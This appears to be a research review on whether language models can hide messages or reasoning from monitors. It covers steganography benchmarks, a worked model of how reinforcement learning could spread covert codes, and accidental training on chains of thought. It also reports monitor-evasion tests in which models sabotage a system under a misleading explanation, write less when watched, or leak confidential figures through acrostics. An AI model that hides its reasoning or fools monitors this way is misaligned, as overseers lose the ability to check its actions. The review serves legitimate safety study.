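A model that can hide a known bit may still be unable to hide its reasoning. According to the conference version of *NEST* (2026), an earlier study by Zolkowski and colleagues, *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs*, found evidence that prompted models could pass hidden messages, but less evidence that they could hide their reasoning. *NEST* tests the two abilities separately.

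In the message test, 34 models from six families had to answer an everyday question while encoding a sequence of digits in the answer. The prompt supplied the digits and a simple letter code, so the models didn't have to calculate the digits or invent a code. Claude Opus 4.5 did best. With four digits to hide, it got 92% of the digits and 54% of the full sequences right. With 16, it got 29% of the digits right and never got a full sequence right.

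Opus 4.5 also encoded every sequence of eight single-digit numbers correctly. This is less impressive than it looks because the numbers were always evenly spaced, and eight single digits can be evenly spaced only if they count up or down by one, as in 1 to 8.

Newer models usually did better, at least within Anthropic's families. Averaged over all lengths, the share of numbers that each model encoded correctly was:

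| Model | Numbers encoded correctly |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31% |

The GPT-5 models did worse than GPT-4.1, but they also refused more often. Their low scores may therefore reflect refusals as well as inability, and training that made them refuse less could reveal an ability the test missed.

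The reasoning test was much harder. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had to solve arithmetic problems, equations or mazes while appearing only to answer an unrelated question. Each model could normally solve the problems with written reasoning but not by answering immediately. An attempt counted as a success if the hidden answer was correct, a monitor detected nothing, and the same model failed the problem both when it answered immediately and when it first wrote 400 dots.

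No model succeeded on more than 11% of the problems in any task, and in most combinations of model and task the rate was zero. Hidden reasoning was often less useful than the meaningless dots. Opus 4.6 solved 128 problems after writing dots that it couldn't solve covertly, and there were none where the reverse was true. This seems to be because the model had to write a coherent cover story and encode its working at the same time.

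These results don't set a firm upper limit. *NEST* didn't train the models and tested only a scheme it gave them. Fine-tuning might make such a scheme easier to use, as it did for the codes based on local word choices in *StegoBench*. *NEST* also leaves out Gemini models because it couldn't reliably turn off their internal reasoning. Its reasoning test excludes Claude Opus 4.7, which refused the preliminary encoding task. It has no results for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5.

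### Does the sender or the receiver fail?

When a hidden message doesn't get through, the sender may have failed to encode it or the receiver may have failed to find it. Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, distinguished the two failures with a program that was given the message and searched the text for it. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote 7,200 texts using encoding rules from the prompt, and each model then tried to recover the messages from its own texts in a fresh conversation.

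The receivers recovered 4,821 messages, or 67%. In 168 other texts, the program could reconstruct a message that the receiver had missed. It found no encoding in the remaining 2,200 or so failures, which suggests that the sender had usually failed to encode the message. But the program recognised only certain patterns. It also found no encoding in 946 (about a fifth) of the texts that receivers had read successfully, so it probably missed some encodings among the failures too.

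GPT-5.4-mini provides clearer evidence of the sender failing. Under one rule, 337 of its 400 texts were too short to hold the message.

Receivers also struggled with text written by another model. On 72 texts by Gemini, Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered 5 messages and GPT-5.4-mini recovered 16. When Tailor and colleagues gave them the correct hidden symbols, Haiku decoded 56 messages exactly and GPT-5.4-mini decoded all 72. Their main difficulty was picking the symbols out of the prose.

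Some of Gemini's texts also look like examples of focal points. The rules specified how to transform a message but sometimes left open how the result should appear in the text. In 675 of Gemini's 2,400 texts, the program found the message in a pattern that the rule hadn't specified, and Gemini recovered 636 of those messages. When the three models read the same 158 texts, nearly all of them by Gemini, Gemini recovered 157 messages, GPT-5.4-mini recovered 19 and Haiku recovered one.

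A copy of the sender may have guessed the unstated detail because it would have made the same choice. Gemini may also be better at extracting symbols, since the other two models often made mistakes even when the researchers told them exactly where and how to look.

Recovering the right phrase doesn't prove that the receiver read every symbol. Tailor and colleagues changed one character in each of 58 hidden messages, and Gemini still returned the original phrase 44 times. It may have corrected an odd spelling to a familiar phrase. That would help models communicate despite errors, but it would also make the code look more exact than it is.

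### Control over written reasoning

To disguise its reasoning, a model would need some control over how it writes that reasoning. Current models have surprisingly little. When told not to mention a word in their reasoning, they often mention it anyway, even when they could easily avoid it in an answer.

In an April 2026 study for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Nishimura-Gasparian measured how much a small amount of training could change this by fine-tuning four open models on worked examples. The examples followed instructions about the form of the reasoning, such as leaving out commas or using another language. Nishimura-Gasparian then tested the models on a mostly different set of instructions.

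The models followed 2.9% of the instructions in the second test before training and 8.8% afterwards. Each training run used about 950 examples, but these results come from versions saved after the first 240. One test instruction, to write in capitals, closely resembled one from training. Leaving it out reduced the average gain slightly, from 5.9 to 5.0 percentage points.

The largest gains were in using a given letter case, avoiding certain words and adding required sentences. A penalty on forbidden strings also rewards avoiding words. But the test allowed synonyms, so a model could pass by rewording, without using a code. Being able to control the form of its reasoning also doesn't guarantee that a model reasons usefully. In one example, a trained model followed an instruction to write "meow" between words and stopped reasoning coherently.

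Such a large relative change after so few examples suggests that the models already had much of the ability. Developers probably won't train for it directly, but Nishimura-Gasparian argues that small, accidental pressures on reasoning could have a similar effect. Compliance rose from 2.6% in GPT-5 to 15.4% in GPT-5.2, and OpenAI seemed unsure why. The study had not yet tested whether more control makes reasoning harder to monitor. OpenAI's open models followed fewer instructions when they reasoned for longer.

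### How rare use could become common

Unlike a reward for hiding information, a request to hide it tells the model to look for a code. In September 2026, Dineen, Ren and colleagues reported in *Despite Instructions* that some pairs of frontier agents improvised covert channels while working on a shared task, without further training and despite instructions to keep the information confidential.

Reinforcement learning could strengthen such behaviour even if it were very rare at first. Suppose a model uses a complete, working code in 1 of every 10,000 samples. A run of 4 million samples, about the size of Roger's longest run on mathematics problems, would contain about 400 examples. If the code led to the right decision only 60% of the time, about 240 of them would succeed, compared with 200 from guessing. That difference is four standard deviations, so chance would rarely produce it.

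What happens next depends on how much each example changes the model. Let p be the share of samples that use the code, and suppose each example makes the code more likely by a fraction g of its current probability. The next sample has a chance p of being an example, so on average p grows by gp². While the code is rare, the number of samples before it becomes common is therefore about

1/(g · p)

with p at its starting value. The table uses g = 0.005, an increase of half a percent per example.

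| Starting rate | Examples in 4 million samples, if the rate stayed the same | Samples before the code becomes common |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 400 | 2 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 40 | 20 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 4 | 200 million |

The pattern doesn't depend on the value of g, which is only an illustration. Reinforcement makes later examples more frequent, so a modest difference in the starting rate can determine whether the code is common or almost absent by the end of a run. If the code started at 1 in 10,000, it would take over halfway through the run, but at 1 in 100,000 it would end only about 25% more frequent than it started.

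Already knowing a code helps a model most when the code is complicated. In the toy model, two habits with a strength of 0.01 raise accuracy by 0.005 percentage points, the same amount as a perfect code used once in 10,000 samples. In both cases, the first useful signal takes roughly 10,000 episodes to appear. When the code combines two wording choices, habits of the same strength take about 100 million episodes to produce that signal. A model that already has the code can try it all at once, so the number of choices doesn't slow it down in the same way.

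This calculation assumes that the receiver understands the code whenever the sender uses it. If each adopted it independently in 1 of 10,000 episodes, both would adopt it in only 1 of 100 million. A run of 4 million episodes would contain an average of 0.04 examples. Focal points could bring the joint rate much closer to 1 in 10,000, because the receiver would already lean towards the sender's convention. Reasoning in writing could also help a single model, because its context contains whatever plan led it to use the code.

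The code also has to earn more reward than the model's other options. Suppose the sender in the car example writes "front panels replaced after an impact" in 1 of 100 descriptions of crashed cars, and the monitor never flags it. Training will reinforce that phrase long before a code that starts at 1 in 10,000. Once the phrase is common, the receiver will be making the right decision without the code, so using the code would add almost no reward. A stricter monitor that caught the phrase would restore the code's advantage, but training could reinforce the code only if the model still used it occasionally. Training on a narrow task tends to make a model's outputs less varied, so the code could disappear before it became useful.

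## How likely is steganography to arise in realistic training?

Researchers who study covert codes design training so that a code would earn reward. AI companies don't, so a code could emerge from their training only if several conditions held at once. The model would have to need information that training penalised it for stating, and be unable to use that information without writing it down. The monitor would have to catch synonyms and plausible excuses, which are easier to learn than a code. The model would also have to produce a working code often enough for the reward to reinforce it.

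Steganography can't be more likely than the least likely of these conditions. But multiplying separate estimates for each would be misleading, because the conditions affect one another. For example, a harder problem is more difficult to solve without writing out the steps, which makes a code more useful, but its solution is also more difficult to hide.

### How company training differs from the experiments

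In the used-car example, the receiver can't do well without the crash history, but the content that companies most want to catch is often less useful to the model. Baker and colleagues' model, for instance, kept doing much of its reward hacking without stating its intentions, so it would have gained little by encoding them.

Companies also put less direct pressure on the reasoning than most experiments on codes do. Skaf and colleagues penalised forbidden strings wherever they occurred in the chain of thought, whereas OpenAI aims to avoid strong optimisation pressure on the chain of thought and continually tests how well it can monitor its models' reasoning. Companies do score final outputs, and penalising them can indirectly remove words from the reasoning too, as it did in the detector experiment.

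Larger models can do more without writing anything down, which makes a code less useful to them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, on competition mathematics without written reasoning. AISI measured the model's time horizon, which is how long people take to solve problems that the model gets right half the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a time horizon of 30.9 minutes for Astra, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI warned that Astra's figure might be too high because the model may have seen some of the problems in training.

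When one model has information that another needs, as in the two-model car example, being able to reason without writing the steps down doesn't help. Training several agents to work together could therefore be more likely to produce codes than training one model to reason.

Language-model monitors would probably catch much of the rewording that a regex misses, which removes one of the easier alternatives to a code. But a misleading explanation can still get past them. In one OpenAI test, the prompt told Astra to sabotage a reconstructed company system without alerting the monitor. Astra sent requests to an unmonitored server while it carried out real benchmark work, and described the change as a narrow, permitted test. The monitor had access to Astra's reasoning and actions but didn't rate them suspicious enough to flag. Training that rewarded this result would reinforce the misleading explanation,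 and the model wouldn't need a code.

Production training also involves far more sampling than the experiments did. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* gives a rough guess that a single run might use ten trillion tokens, ten thousand times as many as Roger's longest run on mathematics problems. If the number of answers grew in proportion, a code that appeared in one answer in 100 million would turn up about 400 times, whereas Roger's run would probably never have contained it. But these answers would help the code spread only where the model would have been penalized for stating the information plainly. Elsewhere, it could state the information and get the same reward.

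Compared with the experiments, production training gives a model many more chances to find a code but much less reward for finding one. Hidden reasoning also requires a problem that is too hard for the model to solve without writing out its reasoning, but easy enough to solve inside an unrelated text. Schulz and colleagues' model performed close to chance by the third hidden step, so the range of suitable problems may be narrow for current models.

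### When the reward saw the reasoning by accident

Companies have sometimes exposed a model's reasoning to the reward by mistake. These errors are the nearest thing to a natural experiment on how production training responds to such pressure. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) describes several of them. ("CoT" is short for chain of thought.)

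In the largest case, a technical error exposed the chain of thought to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic had also exposed Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because the company hadn't decided whether to avoid doing so.

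According to an Anthropic statement that a reader quotes under *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, the 8% error occurred only in training on tasks that use a computer's graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The reader argued that the error should have had no effect, because the reward for such tasks depends on whether the model completes them, regardless of its reasoning. Two replies countered that if a language model calculated the reward, it could have marked down an attempt whose reasoning mentioned cheating, even if its instructions concerned only the result.

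So the reasoning could have affected the reward in 8% of episodes, but it may have actually done so in far fewer.

The car example suggests what would happen if the monitor read only some of the descriptions, chosen at random. The table shows the average reward per car.

| Share of descriptions the monitor reads | Sender discloses | Sender drops the information | Sender uses a perfect code |
|---|---|---|---|
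| 0% | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8% | 0.92 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

At 8%, disclosing the forbidden information gets much more reward than dropping it, so training makes disclosure more common. A perfect code would get slightly more reward than disclosure, but the models are unlikely to learn one, because frequent disclosure shrinks the reward gradients that would teach it.

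Words that don't help with the task don't increase reward, so even a rare penalty makes them less common. We therefore expect accidental exposure to remove remarks the model doesn't need, such as a stated intention to cheat, long before it produces a code. Redwood Research similarly expects such training mainly to change how readily a model writes down thoughts it could keep internal, not to make it much better at thinking without writing.

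However, Anthropic's exposure wasn't spread at random. The pressure was much more concentrated in the three affected areas, and if Mythos Preview could recognise them, it could have learned to reason differently there. Comparing its reasoning in those areas with its reasoning on software tasks would be a better test than looking at the model as a whole. A reader suggested such a comparison, but no results seem to have appeared.

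The available measurements compare successive models. The same error exposed 7.8% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.7 and far fewer for Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that the reduction did not significantly affect how often models escaped notice in SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model carries out a secret side task. It also did not significantly affect how well a monitor could identify the steps a model had taken to solve a problem. This is mildly reassuring, but the models may have differed in other ways. Opus 4.8 could also have inherited habits from earlier models if Anthropic trained it on their reasoning.

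The larger error should have been easy to find. Redwood suggests checking 100 random inputs to the reward. If 8% of all inputs contained reasoning, the chance of seeing none in the sample would be about 1 in 4,000. But the same check would have a 99% chance of missing an error that affected 0.01% of episodes, so Redwood also suggests changing only the reasoning in many recorded attempts and seeing whether the reward changes.

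### OpenAI's accidental exposure

In its post on Anthropic, Redwood credited OpenAI with apparently avoiding this problem. OpenAI later built a system to detect it automatically, scanned its earlier training runs and found similar mistakes. In some runs, the language models that scored attempts could read the chain of thought. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, this affected 1.5% of attempts.

In the OpenAI evidence that Redwood Research reviewed, graders' access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the scores they gave. OpenAI's monitorability score, which measures how well a monitor can infer facts about a model's behaviour from its reasoning, also stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found that its monitorability score was unaffected, but it didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

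These checks are evidence against a large, general loss of useful information, but they are less informative about things a model seldom mentions. Redwood gives the example of a model that mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the exposed attempts and receives a lower score only in those, which would be 15 of every million attempts in the whole run. Even if the model learned to stop mentioning the goals, the graders' average scores and the monitorability score might barely change.

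A small share of a production run can still be a lot of training. If the reasoning changed the score in 1% of the exposed attempts, and the full run used ten trillion tokens, the affected attempts would contain 1.5 billion tokens, more than Roger's longest run. OpenAI also ran experiments on this kind of pressure, and nearly all of them affected more samples than the accidents did. Redwood found the experiments convincing for the properties OpenAI tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, but noted that other properties might change faster.

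Redwood judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the discovery would otherwise have caused. It estimated a roughly 3% chance that the exposure had led the models to suppress mentions of misaligned goals or similar content. That estimate covers only dropping such content, not learning a code to hide it.

Neither company's accident appears to have produced steganography, although the checks weren't ideal for finding it. The monitorability score should fall if a code replaced useful plain language, but it might not if a model used the code alongside ordinary reasoning.

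### Less to monitor, but no sign of a code

GPT-6 Astra's reasoning became less monitorable, even though OpenAI is "fairly confident" that grading the reasoning put no significant direct pressure on it. This doesn't show that Astra uses steganography. Without that pressure, a model gets little reward for learning a code, and the drop in monitorability could have simpler causes.

The main reason was that Astra wrote less. Its chains of thought were shorter than GPT-5.6 Sol's and often left out the evidence that the monitor needed. They were also more often empty or nearly empty, and an empty chain can't contain a code. When OpenAI compared chains of similar length, much of the difference disappeared in several tests.

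OpenAI also instructed Astra to attack a decoy server, and gave a monitor only the chain of thought. The monitor caught every successful attack when the prompt didn't mention monitoring. It caught substantially fewer when the prompt said a monitor would read the reasoning, although the prompt didn't tell Astra to hide anything. Astra wrote much less then, and some of its successful attacks involved no written reasoning. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught all of them.

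In another test, Astra was asked who had been called the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else. It described a sunlit desk and a mug, then answered correctly. Astra probably didn't need the description to reach the answer, since it could simply recall the name, even though the description looks like a cover story.

OpenAI looked for hidden reasoning more directly by telling its models to solve a maths problem secretly while they wrote software. The problems normally took Astra 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, so it couldn't easily solve them without writing out its reasoning. Astra solved them during the software task, but a monitor with access to both its reasoning and its actions detected the maths every time. The monitor had instructions to look for irrelevant maths, which made the maths easier to detect than it would be in ordinary monitoring. Even so, the result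 supports OpenAI's conclusion in its *Safety overview* (2026) that there was no evidence of steganographic reasoning.

The models could hide information that they already had. In one SHADE-Arena task, both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol leaked confidential financial figures in a document. Astra usually put the figures in conspicuously encoded comments, while Sol, the older model, hid them better, using methods such as acrostics and image captions. Both models were instructed to leak the figures, so the result shows what they can do when told to, not what their training had rewarded.

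Less reassuringly, Astra could control its written reasoning better than Sol or GPT-5.5 Thinking. Among chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed instructions about their form or content 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Earlier research had suggested that reinforcement learning reduced this control. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a study in which it fell more than tenfold during training. Astra's control increased instead, and OpenAI was still investigating why. The increase accompanied an improvement in Astra's performance without written reasoning.

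The maths test suggests that, even with this control, Astra still can't disguise its reasoning while doing a long calculation. But developers can no longer assume that more reinforcement learning will make disguise harder.

### Unreadable reasoning without a penalty

Some models write strange reasoning even when their training doesn't seem to reward hiding it. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Jose tested 14 models on difficult science questions. Every model trained to reason through reinforcement learning, except the Claude models, sometimes wrote unrelated words and fragments of other languages in its reasoning, then answered in clear prose. DeepSeek-V3, from which DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1, almost never did this, so reinforcement learning was probably the cause.

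Jose then tested whether one of these models, QwQ, needed the strange text. He cut off its reasoning where the text became hard to read and asked for an immediate answer. Jose reports that accuracy fell by 53%, while his forum summary gives a 36% increase in wrong answers. The two figures would agree if accuracy fell by 36 percentage points from about 68%.

The cut removed any readable reasoning that came after the strange text, so this result doesn't by itself show that the model was using the strange text. A commenter pointed out that a model might write nonsense and then do a useful calculation in plain words, and the cut would remove both. Jose repeated the test with the text divided into pieces a tenth as long, which located the cut more precisely, and got similar results. This version still removed everything after the cut.

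A fairer test would delete only the nonsense and then train the model on the cleaned text so it could adapt to the gaps. The commenter expected accuracy to fall by no more than 3%. Jose expected a larger fall for models whose reasoning was especially hard to read, because even capable language models struggled to tell which words mattered.

Jose also sampled 100 answers to each question and compared readability with success. If QwQ had found a private language that worked better than English, its less readable attempts should have succeeded more often. The correlation averaged only 0.061, and its direction varied between questions. The strange text could still have served the same purpose as ordinary reasoning, but it doesn't seem to have worked noticeably better. Jose therefore considers complex steganography unlikely.

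The readability ratings are uncertain. Another researcher had trouble reproducing the results for R1 and found that different grading models disagreed. Some graders may have penalised Chinese text that made sense in context. When this researcher gave QwQ complete chains of thought to continue from, the less readable ones led to more correct answers, but the difference disappeared after accounting for the chains' length.

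In January 2026, *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* reported that researchers produced similar text by making a small model's sampling much more random during training and rewarding varied output. On school maths problems, the model wrote more and more unrelated words and symbols, but its accuracy held steady or improved. The steps it needed remained readable between the stretches of nonsense. The model seemed to have learned to ignore the odd words, although some of them appeared in several independent runs and might look like a shared code.

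Frequent nonsense provides variation, but neither of the two habits that a code needs. One reader expected the model to start using the nonsense if it were trained for longer, because using it occasionally would earn at least as much reward as always ignoring it. Even if both habits developed, the result would be encoded reasoning rather than steganography, because any monitor could see that the text was abnormal.

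### Where researchers disagree

Karpov thinks steganography is unlikely to arise without anyone teaching it, but could be very serious if it did. The difficulty of learning it and the weak direct pressure towards it in company training both support a low probability. In 2025, Anthropic also reported that even deliberate training had failed to make one of its models reason usefully towards a harmful goal without monitors noticing. The evidence about how serious steganography would be is more indirect. A single hidden bit could be enough to warn another agent about a test, but hiding a detailed plan would need far more capacity than any trained code has shown.

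The low probability of steganography applies only to codes that models develop by themselves. People can also teach a model a simple code, as in *StegoBench*. Such misuse is a real possibility, but it doesn't make accidental codes more likely.

Other researchers expect scale to remove much of the barrier, and Roger thought better training would very probably be enough for a model to encode a single hidden bit. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success at signalling to a copy of itself supports this view for short messages.

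The evidence for hidden reasoning is weaker. Astra is much more capable than the models in the early experiments and controls its reasoning much better, but OpenAI's monitors still caught it when the task required a long calculation. OpenAI tested Astra by giving it instructions, not by rewarding it for hiding calculations, so the result doesn't settle what training could achieve. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that combines a frontier model, production-scale reinforcement learning, a direct penalty on useful reasoning, and a monitor that catches the easier alternatives. A company would have good reason not to try this on a model it planned to release.

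A third group worries more about reasoning that models leave out or express unclearly. Redwood Research warns developers against focusing too much on accidental grading, because training on outputs, or on text from earlier models, may make reasoning more unreliable than accidental grading does. In its earlier post, contributor Ryan guesses that Anthropic's models write down considerably less of their thinking than OpenAI's do. He attributes this mainly to models treating their reasoning and their answers as similar kinds of text, so that training one also changes the other. The detector experiment supports this mechanism in a small model, but nobody has publicly measured how much it contributes in production models.

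Shortened reasoning can be hard to read, but its remaining words usually keep their ordinary meanings. AISI found Astra's compressed reasoning generally understandable, with some unclear phrases that more context might explain. To be a code, those phrases would have to carry a meaning that a capable outside reader couldn't recover. Some people see unclear reasoning as an early stage of steganography. One commenter on *OpenAI detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* argued this about a model that had begun to omit words such as "the" and "is", but later called part of the argument overstated.

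The evidence for missing reasoning is much stronger than the evidence for hidden reasoning. Astra's short and empty chains of thought already make some misbehaviour harder to detect, and the model didn't have to overcome the learning problem to produce them. But a model can leave out only the reasoning it can do silently. On this basis, OpenAI suggests that Astra's ability to evade monitors may be largely confined to tasks that don't need written reasoning. If a later model learned to reason in a covert code, it could also evade monitors on tasks that need it, with a chain of thought that is long, readable and misleading.
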